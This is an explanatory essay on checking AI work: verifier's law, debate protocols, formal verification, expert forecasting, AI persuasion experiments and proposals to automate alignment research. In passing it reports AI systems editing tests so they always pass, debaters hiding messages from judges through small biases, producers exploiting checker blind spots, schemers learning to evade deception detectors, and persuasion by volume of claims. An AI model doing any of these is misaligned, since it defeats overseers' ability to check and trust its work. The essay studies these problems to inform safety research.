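Getting better at recognising good answers would hardly help. If the checker accepted all 100 of them and still let through 5% of the bad ones, the share of accepted answers that are good would rise only from 16% to 17%. A second checker of the same quality helps much more if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Requiring both to accept leaves about 90 good answers and 25 bad ones, so 78% are good. But if both checkers accept the same bad answers, the second removes none of them. This is the difficulty with tasks that are hard to supervise, where people's errors are biased in the same direction.

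A better producer also helps. If half of its answers were good, 95% of those the original checker accepted would be good. Christiano's everyday examples mostly involve honest people who know their field, so the checks that work on them may fail on a source that is usually wrong.

So far the producer has ignored the checker. The simplest way to get an answer accepted is to keep submitting answers until one passes. With the original checker this takes about 17 attempts on average, and the answer that passes is still bad about five times out of six. Asking for another try, as Christiano suggested, therefore works well only if the checker rarely accepts bad answers, because each attempt is another chance for a bad answer to pass.

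A more capable producer would learn which mistakes the checker misses and make those. The 5% figure came from ordinary bad answers, so it would no longer apply. If half of the bad answers get through, only 2% of the accepted ones are good, which is barely better than choosing without a check.

Another LessWrong discussion made this point by counting. Of all possible ten-page documents that look like good alignment proposals, only a small fraction are good, so a search for documents that look good will mostly find bad ones. A reply noted that the same argument applies to documents written by people, who nevertheless produce good ones. The count doesn't account for how the author searches. Someone who tries to solve the problem and then writes down the result is much more likely to produce a good proposal than someone who is only trying to impress the reader.

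With a proof checker, the producer can still exploit a badly written theorem, but it gains nothing by making an invalid proof more persuasive.

### Which tasks training can master

Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, deliberately makes the producer aim at acceptance. The AI tries many answers, a check scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. AI researcher Jason Wei concludes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He calls this verifier's law and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He gives five conditions:

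1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, as well as pass or fail them.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. A computer can check almost instantly whether they fit and measure the outer hexagon, it can do this for thousands of arrangements, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. Google's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly proposes solutions and keeps improving the ones that score well, suits problems like this. Wei notes that when a check can only pass or fail an answer, developers can still get a graded score by averaging over many problems.

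People can also make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. Writing the answer key to a mathematics competition may take hours, but marking any number of answers is then trivial. A good set of tests does the same for a programming exercise. Preparation works less well for some tasks, such as Wei's example of naming a Dutch footballer, where a list of famous players helps but doesn't cover everyone.

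Wei supports his law by observing that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because he also says that benchmarks that fail the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. The benchmark record therefore contains few tasks that are hard to check, and it can't show how well AI does on them. Training an AI on checkable tasks might also make it better at others, and the law doesn't specify how much.

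The fourth condition is the hardest to meet outside mathematics, and failing to meet it does harm because training then rewards whatever the check wrongly accepts. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, note that AI systems often cheat when a programming training environment is even slightly flawed, for instance by editing the tests so that they always pass. In some cases, the systems then behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to programming.

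The earlier question of whether a town should build a bridge meets almost none of Wei's conditions, so training an AI to give good advice on it would need a different kind of check.

### Interactive proofs and debate

Interactive proofs can check more claims than a witness can. The 2022 post on pivotal acts proposed using them to question a boxed oracle. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man holds them behind his back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend has to say whether he swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, the friend will be right every time. If they don't, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 right answers, the man can be almost certain that the colours differ, without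 seeing the difference or trusting his friend.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle every question in PSPACE if the prover is powerful enough. PSPACE is the class of questions a computer can answer with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and, as far as anyone can tell, much more.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using a second AI to expose the first one's mistakes. Both AIs see a question and give an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards each debater only for winning. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that honesty would be the best strategy.

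"AI Safety via Debate" proves a theorem in which a fast program replaces the human judge. Without a debate, the program can settle questions in NP by checking a single answer. It can settle more questions if an opponent replies, and each further round may add more. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, a debate between perfect players can settle every question in PSPACE.

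The method works well for counting primes. There are six below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is correct, so Bob challenges the second. Alice now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again challenges the second count. She says there is one prime among 12 and 13 and another among 14 and 15. Bob challenges the claim about 14 and 15, and Alice has to name the prime. She says 15, which the judge rejects because it is divisible by 3.

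However Alice splits a false total, at least one part must also be false. Each round halves the range, so a debate about all the numbers below 2<sup>100</sup> takes 100 rounds. The judge tests a single number at the end. The best direct counting method that Irving and colleagues knew takes on the order of 2<sup>50</sup> steps.

Debate also offers a partial answer to the question of when to believe an AI that reports no more problems. If Bob would win by finding a flaw, and he looks as hard as he can without finding one, that is some evidence that there is none. It is good evidence only if Bob is able to find the flaws that Alice can hide.

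In the theorem, Bob can always catch Alice because both debaters play perfectly. Real debaters can't, since Bob has to know the true count in each half to catch her, and for a large enough range neither of them could work it out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls the assumption of unlimited computing power too strong. When computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can, with little computation, build a long argument that contains a mistake somewhere but that the opponent can't refute in a reasonable time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

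Li and colleagues propose a way to deal with it for some questions. Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are sound and support it, and she says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding one she is wrong about. After ten checks, his chance of having found at least one is about 95%.

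If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake would overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The protocol therefore lets him object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if he is right. This rules out the long, fragile arguments in which a flaw is easiest to hide, but it also rules out equally fragile honest arguments, such as long proofs in which every step has to hold. People would need another way to check those.

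Catching a lie takes more debates when the evidence for each claim is itself disputed. If each claim rests on 99 sub-claims, and this continues for five layers, there are about 9.5 billion sub-claims at the bottom. If Bob has a one in four chance of following the lie at each layer, he reaches a false statement at the bottom about once in 1,024 debates, so he needs roughly 3,000 debates for a 95% chance of catching it. That is far fewer than 9.5 billion checks, but still a lot of work for human judges. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only consult human judgement as a black box.

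All of this depends on the judge getting the last step right. A judge who believed 15 was prime would have accepted Alice's false total, and her other statements would have looked consistent. Irving and colleagues worried that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. They suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, training the judges, or using debate only for questions on which people judge well. Voting helps when the judges make different mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake they share. Experiments are needed to find out whether people judge well enough.

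A judge doesn't always need to understand the subject. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the debaters might narrow their disagreement to one inference about "functors", a term from abstract mathematics. A judge who has never heard of functors can still see whether the conclusion follows from statements both sides accept. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about relying on this, since a step can look logical and still hide a mistake.

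Even a judge who always reaches the right verdict may learn only what the debaters choose to reveal. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any that is too far off. A debater can alter each report slightly without losing, and use the alterations to pass the judge information about something else. The amount of information passed this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Christiano described a similar problem in 2010, in which a genie could choose the most harmful of several valid proofs. Holland and colleagues suggest having the opponent also look for small biases that persist over many rounds, which limits this particular strategy.

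The theorem also needs a precisely stated question. "How many primes are there below 2<sup>100</sup>?" is one, and a computer could in principle answer it by counting. Wentworth wanted to know which refrigerator would be best for him by his own long-term values. He couldn't write down a test for that, even with unlimited computing power, because nobody has said exactly what would count as the right answer. As one commenter told him, this makes it a different kind of problem from the ones that complexity theory sorts into classes.

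The example of the 99 papers has the same gap. Alice and Bob can argue about whether each paper supports the claim only because everyone has agreed beforehand that a majority of papers would settle it. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their result may fail when people can't formalise their criteria for judging, or when the AI has to rely on powerful but informal reasoning. They also doubted that a debate that follows one line of argument would always combine many pieces of evidence correctly. Such a debate works when the pieces add up, as the primes do. The benefits and costs of a bridge add up only once people agree on how much each should count.

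## Policy, strategy and values: arguments and the record of human judgement

Nobody can check mechanically whether a town should build a bridge, partly because people disagree about how much each benefit should count. Other possible reasons are that nobody has said what would make an answer good, that the outcome comes years later, or that nobody ever sees what the rejected alternative would have done. Better methods could remove these other three obstacles in some cases, but they can do much less about the disagreement.

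A council that asks for a "more liveable" city centre hasn't given a criterion, but people can often work one out. Mathematicians had no exact definition of a mechanical procedure until the 1930s, when Turing and others wrote one down and could then prove what such procedures can and can't do. Somebody still has to judge whether a definition of liveability captures what residents care about, just as the user of a proof checker has to judge whether the theorem means what it should.

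When the outcome comes late, better forecasts help, and so do early signs. Researchers in a vaccine trial can measure antibodies long before anyone knows how many people will fall ill. But early signs are proxies and can mislead.

The best way to find out what the other option would have done is to try both. A government can offer places on a training course by lottery and later compare the winners' jobs with the losers'. This works only when the same choice comes up many times, so strategy is much easier to check in games than in war. A chess program can play thousands of games, and the rules determine who won, so people can know that it plays well without examining its moves. A general may have an equally clear aim, but he fights the war once, against an enemy who reacts to his plan.

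Evidence reduces a disagreement about what is good only when it rests on a factual mistake. Two councillors may disagree about a curfew because one wrongly believes it prevents burglaries. If they agree about everything the curfew would do and still weigh safety and freedom differently, no measurement will resolve their disagreement. A vote decides what the council does, but it doesn't show that the losing side was wrong.

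### Whether to raise a congestion charge

Suppose a city charges drivers £10 a day to enter its centre, and an AI advises the council to raise the charge to £15. The figures are invented, but the advice involves all four difficulties.

Part of the decision to raise a city's daily driving charge from £10 to £15 is arithmetic. If 80,000 drivers pay £10 on each of 250 days a year, the city collects £200 million. If the charge rises to £15 and 12% of them stop driving in, the remaining 70,400 pay £264 million. Anyone can check these figures, and can also work out that the city would collect less than before only if more than a third of the drivers stayed away.

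The 12% is a forecast, and data from the cameras that enforce the charge will show within a year whether it was right. The council will have voted by then, but the result will still be useful because the council can lower the charge again.

The claim that the higher charge would cause the fall is harder to test. Traffic might drop by 12% because a new railway line opened. If traffic in a similar city without a higher charge fell by 5% over the same year, the council might credit the charge with the remaining seven percentage points, but that assumes traffic in the two cities would otherwise have changed alike. The council could also choose at random each week whether to charge £10 or £15. That would measure how drivers respond from week to week, but it would miss people who sell their cars only after a year of paying £15.

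Then the council has to weigh gains against losses. The remaining drivers pay £352,000 more a day. The 9,600 who stop were willing to pay £10 but not £15, so each loses between nothing and £5. If those losses are evenly spread, they total about £24,000 a day. The city gains £256,000, so drivers and city together are £120,000 a day worse off before counting the time saved. If 200,000 people in cars and buses save three minutes each, they save 10,000 hours in total. Leaving aside cleaner air and all other effects, the higher charge would then be worthwhile if an hour is worth more than £12.

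That calculation weights every pound equally. If a quarter of the drivers' losses fall on people with low incomes, and a councillor thinks those losses should count double, the hour has to be worth more than £21.40.

| Value of an hour saved | Net daily benefit, all pounds equal | Net daily benefit, poorer drivers' losses doubled |
|---|---|---|
| £8 | −£40,000 | −£134,000 |
| £15 | £30,000 | −£64,000 |
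| £25 | £130,000 | £36,000 |

A calculator can confirm every entry, and traffic counts and travel times can test the forecasts behind them, but no check can settle which column the council should use. The arithmetic still reduces what councillors have to agree on. If they all value an hour at £25, they can approve the charge whether they give a poor driver's pound a weight of one or two. The answer changes only if the weight is above about 2.4.

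### Proposals for formal models of society and values

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, expect mechanical checks to reach much further than this. They hold that people can precisely model social systems, as well as physical and digital ones, and define limits on what anyone may do in them. An AI that recommended an action would have to prove that the action stayed within those limits, and secure hardware would block any action without a valid proof. People would still write the limits, with an AI helping them spot omissions. The most general limits might encode basic human values.

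Their main argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every situation the axioms allow can be proved from them. A computer has a finite number of states. They reason that if it cannot be proved safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful enough adversary may find it.

This is a good argument about a machine that somebody has described exactly. For a city, the axioms would include a guess about how drivers respond to prices. An AI could derive a 12% fall in traffic from that guess, and the proof would still be valid if the guess was wrong and traffic didn't fall. Tegmark and Omohundro's most convincing examples are about computers, such as a guarantee that nobody can log in without valid credentials. They list a framework for "provably compliant governance" among the unsolved problems.

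In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gave what he called a toy example of something researchers could already do. An AI had learned to add numbers, an automatic method turned what it had learned into an ordinary program, and a proof showed that the program adds any numbers correctly. He also argued that the law should forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it forbids the sale of drugs without them. But the bounds for drugs come from trials on patients, and experts judge whether the benefits justify the risks, so the comparison supports careful measurement more than it supports proof.

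Critics doubt that anyone can build the models. In another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that one such proposal amounted to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety. The Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, shows what existing methods can and can't do. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain design errors in its landing system, but the tool couldn't rule out a defective transistor, and nobody had a proof that the rover would land safely.

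Defenders answer that people can design systems that are easy to verify, so they needn't verify the world as they find it. That may well work for a lock or an operating system, but it doesn't extend to things people can't design, such as a city's drivers.

A more modest proposal is to check only whether a decision follows written rules. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) suggest that a named authority publish each rule as a formula that a computer can evaluate. The formula takes signed documents and the AI's decision, and returns 1 if they comply. The AI supplies a proof with its decision, and an independent program checks the proof before anyone acts. The organisation also makes a sealed, dated record of the decision and proof, so that it can't quietly replace either before an audit. Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax calculations, the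 behaviour of self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations.

The same method could determine whether a particular driver owes the congestion charge. It would not detect a forged disability permit or show that the council had forgotten to exempt carers. Avni and colleagues exclude free prose, the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the rules from its scope. The decisions it does cover are still important, since a wrong tax bill can ruin a household. They count against the strong claim that no important answer can be checked mechanically.

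*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) applies the randomised questioning of interactive proofs to an AI's values. In one scheme, every rule in the system that controls the AI's behaviour gets its own prime number, and the number for a behaviour is the product of the rules that led to it. In a small example with a robot, one sequence of steps gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558, where 31 stands for the step "Is task ethical?". Since 558 is divisible by 31, a checker knows the robot went through that step. The checker can ask about many behaviours chosen at random, and put the same questions to several AIs that can't communicate.

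The division shows that the robot asked whether the task was ethical, but not whether it answered correctly. Carlson acknowledges that nobody can currently state ethical axioms precisely in general, and calls the methods "necessary but not sufficient" for human safety.

Carlson suggests that values are aligned when all transactions are voluntary and free of fraud. This criterion gives no neutral verdict on the congestion charge. An opponent can say that the city forces drivers to pay, and a supporter can say that drivers force delays and fumes on everyone else. To make the criterion precise enough for a machine, somebody would have to decide which of these counts as force, which is most of what the two sides dispute.

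### How well experts judge without a check

When people can't check an answer, they usually rely on experts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured how well this works in politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on these subjects. A typical question had three possible outcomes: no change, more of something, or less of it. On average the experts did about as well as someone who gave each outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. About 15% of the events they considered impossible happened.

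Forecasters can do much better than that. From 2011 to 2015 Tetlock helped run a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers answered around 500 questions, most of which could be settled within a year or so. The best 2%, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, generally remained good in later years, which could hardly have been luck. Short training and teamwork also improved accuracy.

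Tetlock could identify superforecasters only because he could compare their forecasts with what happened. In his earlier study, experts' accuracy fell towards chance as forecasts reached about five years ahead. A superforecaster's record is therefore a good reason to believe their forecast of next year's traffic, but a weak reason to believe their forecast of the city in 2050.

People can test an AI's forecasts in the same way. If it commits to its answers before the events, they can measure its accuracy without understanding or trusting its reasoning. They would still have to judge whether its skill carries over to questions that never resolve, and a hostile AI might be honest only where a lie would be discovered, as Bostrom warned about oracles.

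*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, explains why some experts deserve more trust than others. Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgement, and Klein for his studies of skilled people such as fire commanders. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the surroundings contain regular clues to what will happen and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters often meet both conditions, while people who pick shares or forecast politics years ahead don't. Kahneman and Klein warned that experts can feel just as confident when the conditions are missing.

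By this standard, an engineer who adjusts traffic lights and watches the queues has a good chance of becoming an expert. Someone who advises cities on whether to introduce a congestion charge may see only a handful of cases in a career, each with different politics, roads and weather. Kahneman and Klein were reviewing earlier research, so they explain the pattern but do not measure it again.

Science has more feedback than politics, but it can be slow. In a project published in 2015, about 270 researchers repeated 100 psychology studies that had appeared in three journals in 2008. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but the project reproduced only 36% of the results it tested. The effects in the repeats were on average about half as large as in the originals. A failed repeat doesn't prove the original wrong, because chance or a difference in the participants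 can also explain it, but the original estimates were mostly too large. The project took several years, and policies are rarely tried a second time.

### Whether approval can stand in for a check

Questioning an AI until its answers seem convincing would be a reasonable approach for a council that can't check the AI's advice, if good answers were more convincing than bad ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reasons to doubt that they are. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

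The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and each spent about eight paid hours preparing. Compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. AI was still 4.1 points ahead after the debaters had practised against it and seen what it would have written in their place. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7p, and one with AI raised it by about 21p.

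AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People were also bad at telling when they were being misled. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

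Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline is little comfort when the advice is about a vote next week, because people will vote before the effect has had months to fade.

The participants were volunteers in an online study, with nothing at stake and no duty to find mistakes, and only one side argued. A council with its own analysts and an opposing AI might do considerably better. Slower and shorter messages would also help, but they would only make the AI as persuasive as an elite debater. The experiments show that people can approve of a policy for reasons that have little to do with whether the claims for it are true. Training an AI to win approval would therefore reward it for making more claims, and much less for making accurate ones.

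### Wei Dai's argument about values

Answers to questions about values are perhaps the hardest to check, because a bad answer may never lead to anything that people recognise as a failure. Wei Dai (2019) claims in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that a good long-term future depends on answering many hard philosophical questions correctly, such as whether insects or some AI programs deserve moral concern.

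Wei Dai considers five ways this could go well. People could solve the problems first and build the answers into AI. They could come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program it into AI. AI could learn such reasoning from people. Humanity could halt technological progress and spend thousands or millions of years thinking. Or AIs could remain open to correction and protect users who care about philosophy until they had found the answers. Wei Dai expects something would probably go wrong on each of these paths.

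A companion post, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, explains why checking is so hard here. A proof ends a mathematical dispute, perhaps after a round or two of corrections. Philosophical disputes may continue indefinitely, whereas the theorem about AI debate limits the number of rounds in advance. Wei Dai compares philosophy to a computer that can revise its answer any number of times and eventually settles on the right one, though an observer can't tell whether it already has. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual research" for similar questions, which neither experiments nor formal methods can settle.

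The post divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both. Developers might train an AI to imitate people's evaluations and then search for the arguments it rates highest. Wei Dai accepts that this could work, but sees no reason to be confident that leaving out the rest would avoid disaster. The persuasion experiments add to the worry, since such a search could easily find wrong arguments that people rate highly.

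One commenter suggested building several models of philosophical reasoning, improving them, and acting on answers that were acceptable under most of them. Wei Dai replied that the models might share errors nobody had thought to test for, including whole classes of problems that people hadn't yet noticed.

Other readers questioned whether people need the answers at all. In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, the user Shmi pointed out that physicists had made quantum electrodynamics extremely precise without resolving its mathematical inconsistencies. Work on AI might similarly succeed with its philosophical foundations unfinished. Another user, William_S, suggested that a fairly good future might need far less philosophy than the best possible one. Wei Dai agreed there was a significant chance of this, but didn't want to rely on it.

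The AI researcher Rohin Shah was most hopeful about AIs that accept correction, provided their overseers were careful. Such overseers would know their values might drift and tell the AI to guard against it. The AI could put off any question that might corrupt them, and help them work out which questions those are. Wei Dai answered that companies compete for customers, many of whom won't be careful, and that in a fast-moving world the AI may need answers before anyone knows which questions are safe to ask. He added that developers have more reason to improve an AI's technical ability than its philosophical ability. Shah agreed that these were arguments against expecting the approach to "just work", but thought most of them applied equally to the alternatives. He also saw no reason why an AI that accepts correction couldn't help with the philosophy.

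An AI could surely suggest arguments and objections that people had missed, so Shah's answer is persuasive about the work itself, but it is less persuasive about how people would know when to accept the result. Wei Dai hopes for a theory of philosophical reasoning good enough to let an AI distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Such a theory would come close to providing the missing check, but as Wei Dai points out, finding it is itself a philosophical problem. People would have to judge the theory before they could use it.

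They may also find that some of these questions have no correct answer. If no fact determines whether an insect's pain counts for a thousandth of a person's or some other fraction, there is no right figure to discover. People will have to choose one, as the councillors have to choose how much weight to give a poor driver's pound.

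## The case for handing alignment research to AI, and the objections

People who can't check a conclusion about safety mechanically could still hand the research to an AI and judge what it produces. Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed this for alignment research in a March 2022 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He called the goal a minimal viable product, a business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. He used it to mean an AI just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems.

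Leike started from the premise that people can solve only a tiny share of all possible problems, and that a permanent solution to alignment may not be among them. The AI he had in mind would only have to match the best human researchers. It could work faster and try more ideas at once, so a company short of qualified people could buy computing power instead. It wouldn't need the open internet, and its output wouldn't have to reflect everything it had learned, as long as some of that output was helpful.

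The plan depends on people recognising good work. Leike found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one, and he asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future model would look like, or the best of a million. His talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* claims that academic research in general is also much easier to evaluate than to produce. He also argued that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI's help, they won't adopt good proposals from human researchers either.

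OpenAI made this its official plan in 2023. A team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever would build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years, according to the AXRP podcast interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

### Picking the best of a million ideas

In the comments on Leike's proposal, Wentworth objected that choosing the ideas that look best to a reviewer also favours ideas that fool the reviewer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking what people care about once they select strongly for high scores on it.

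Suppose an idea's score is its true quality plus the reviewer's error, and that the two are independent and follow the same bell curve. On average, the top-scoring idea out of 100 will be about 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical idea, and the top-scoring idea out of a million will be about 3.4 better. So Leike's wider choice helps a lot, even when half the variation in the reviewer's scores is error.

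Now suppose that one idea in 10,000 contains a persuasive mistake that raises its score by ten standard deviations. A batch of 100 ideas will rarely include one, but a batch of a million will include about 100, and one of these flawed ideas will almost certainly win. The winner's true quality will be only about 1.8 standard deviations above average, as if the reviewer had chosen from 100 ideas.

Christiano answered that nobody knew how common such ideas are in alignment research. He placed the field somewhere between mathematics, where good work is far easier to recognise than to produce, and subjects in which everything rests on complicated judgements. Wentworth thought the difference was that mathematics, physics and computer science have precise formulations of their basic concepts, which hold up even when somebody searches hard for a way around them. For example, alphabetical order can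 be defined so exactly that no sorting program can satisfy the definition with a jumbled list. Nobody can define honesty in an AI that precisely. Wentworth considered finding such formulations the main purpose of foundational work on alignment.

Christiano replied that people can recognise a good formulation more easily than they can invent one. Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure supports him, since many people who could never have found it can see that it fits. But Leike's reviewers would have to start before anyone had found the definitions alignment needs, and Wentworth's objection applies to that period.

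Another commenter thought people were too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and pointed to the history of cryptography. Christiano said that good ciphers are clearly easier to recognise than to design. The commenter replied that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, might have taken a tenth of the time cryptographers spent learning what attacks a good cipher must withstand, and that they still can't prove AES is secure. If that rough guess is right, judging one cipher is easy only because cryptographers had already done the long work of learning how. Alignment is a young field and has done much less of this preparation. Christiano also said in the same thread that people who do alignment research themselves will know better what to look for in an AI's work.

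Leike's argument that people would have to judge human proposals anyway has also been disputed. A human researcher's proposal may contain honest mistakes, but it is unlikely to have come from a search for whatever looks secure. People who accept it also rely partly on what they know about its author.

Leike himself thought it unlikely that unaided reviewers could reliably reject every bad proposal, though he wasn't certain that they would fail with the first systems able to do useful alignment research. He hoped that people with AI assistance would be better at judging proposals than at producing them.

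### Training an AI to have better views than its trainers

Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025) goes further than Leike's proposal by considering when people could stop supervising. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, says a company has passed the buck once AI agents do most of its AI research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. He thinks this is safer than keeping people in charge if the agents are more capable than the people they replace and at least as trustworthy. A company could test capability by removing 2024 safety research from an AI's training data and asking it to rediscover the results. Clymer expects trustworthiness to be harder to establish.

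Yudkowsky asked in the comments how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could get an AI they can trust to report good ones. He imagined Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, trying in 2020 to train an AI to say whether the foundation's expectation of AGI around 2050 rested on groundless thinking and social conformity. In this scenario, the foundation may use only its own writings. Whenever it holds an essay contest for its critics, the judges give the prize to someone who says the risk is even smaller than the foundation believes. An AI trained on those verdicts would learn to reassure the judges. Yudkowsky said his own institute, MIRI, would face the same problem.

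Clymer first suggested a chain of simulations. An AI that faithfully imitates three months of Yudkowsky's work would help build one that imitates six months, then twelve, and eventually decades. Each step would be small, so each simulation would mainly have to make sure its successor wasn't pretending to be trustworthy. Yudkowsky didn't believe anyone could train an AI to imitate him successfully without its becoming dangerous. Wentworth objected that several people with three months each often can't do what one person does in six, because some thinking has to happen in order. Clymer agreed that the scheme was probably poor and said he had meant it only as an illustration.

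Clymer expected developers to give an AI most of its ability by training it on tasks with clear right answers, then train it further on tasks that are hard to check. Wentworth asked why skill at the first kind should carry over to judging whether the next AI is safe. Clymer replied that the last stage of training should teach the AI to imitate how people improve their views, not to repeat the views they hold now. The trainers would check whether it changes its mind in response to new evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do. If it does, and if it isn't deceiving them, he would expect a long period of AI thinking to end about as well as a long period of human thinking.

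This would help Open Philanthropy if its judges recognise good reasoning more reliably than good conclusions. They could train the AI on forecasts about elections and harvests, where events show who updated sensibly, and ask it about AGI only at the end. That would be better than rewarding essays they agree with. But conformity also affects what people regard as a sensible response to evidence, so if the judges score the AI's reasoning about AGI, they can repeat their old mistake. If they don't score it, they depend on the carry-over that Wentworth asked about, and Clymer offered no evidence for that in the thread.

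By the end, Clymer and his critics agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. He accepted that training an AI to echo people's present opinions on alignment would be far worse than giving people more time to think, and that the plan fails if the AI is scheming, which means deceiving its trainers in pursuit of its own goals. It remained open whether good reasoning carries over to questions whose answers can't be checked, and whether trainers can tell that an AI isn't scheming.

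One commenter asked what a developer should do after catching an AI in deceptive reasoning. Training it until the detector stops flagging it may only teach it to hide that reasoning. Another commenter suggested that developers should instead discard the model, train a new one by a different method, and use the detector only to test the result.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of the training methods produce a schemer, and a detector flags 80% of schemers and 10% of honest models. If training against the detector only teaches schemers to hide, every model eventually passes and half of them are schemers. If the developer instead discards flagged models and picks the next method at random, only 18% of the models that pass are schemers. But if 95% of the methods produce schemers, that figure rises to 81%. The advantage also shrinks if the developer learns from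 each rejection which methods get past the detector, because that amounts to training against it slowly.

Clymer thought that how often scheming occurs and how hard it is to prevent were messy empirical questions on which researchers could make progress. The commenter who had raised the problem replied that researchers mostly won't know whether they have removed the scheming or just the signs of it, and considered this close to the whole difficulty of alignment.

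### Judging the work and judging its source

Carlsmith gave the fullest defence of automating alignment research in his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He adopts Leike's term and defines it as an AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. An aligned superintelligence would fit that definition, so building such a researcher can't be harder than solving the whole alignment problem directly, and Carlsmith expects it to be much easier. He also thinks automation may be necessary, because a small number of slow human researchers could never keep pace if AI speeds up research on AI capabilities.

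Carlsmith at first sets scheming aside. An AI that isn't scheming can still tell reviewers what suits their biases, cheat on a test, or produce work they don't know how to judge. To deal with this, he distinguishes two ways of evaluating work. Output-focused evaluation examines the work itself, as when a physicist reads a string theory textbook and tries to follow it. Process-focused evaluation examines how the work was produced, which for the textbook includes the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the quality of the peer review.

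Most judgements depend on both the work itself and what we know about its source. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be worthless as evidence. A manager reviewing an employee's code may catch accidental bugs but miss deliberate ones, which is good enough if the manager has grounds to trust the employee. Carlsmith had to look hard for a judgement that doesn't depend on the source at all, and his example was multiplying two primes to confirm a factorization, which is a mechanical check.

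AI can strengthen output-focused evaluation through scalable oversight, which means methods that let people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Examples include debate and splitting the work into small parts for separate review. Carlsmith doubts that either would let a crowd of untrained online workers assess new research in string theory. But the AI he wants for alignment research would work only at the level of top experts, so its reviewers wouldn't have to judge anything far beyond human ability.

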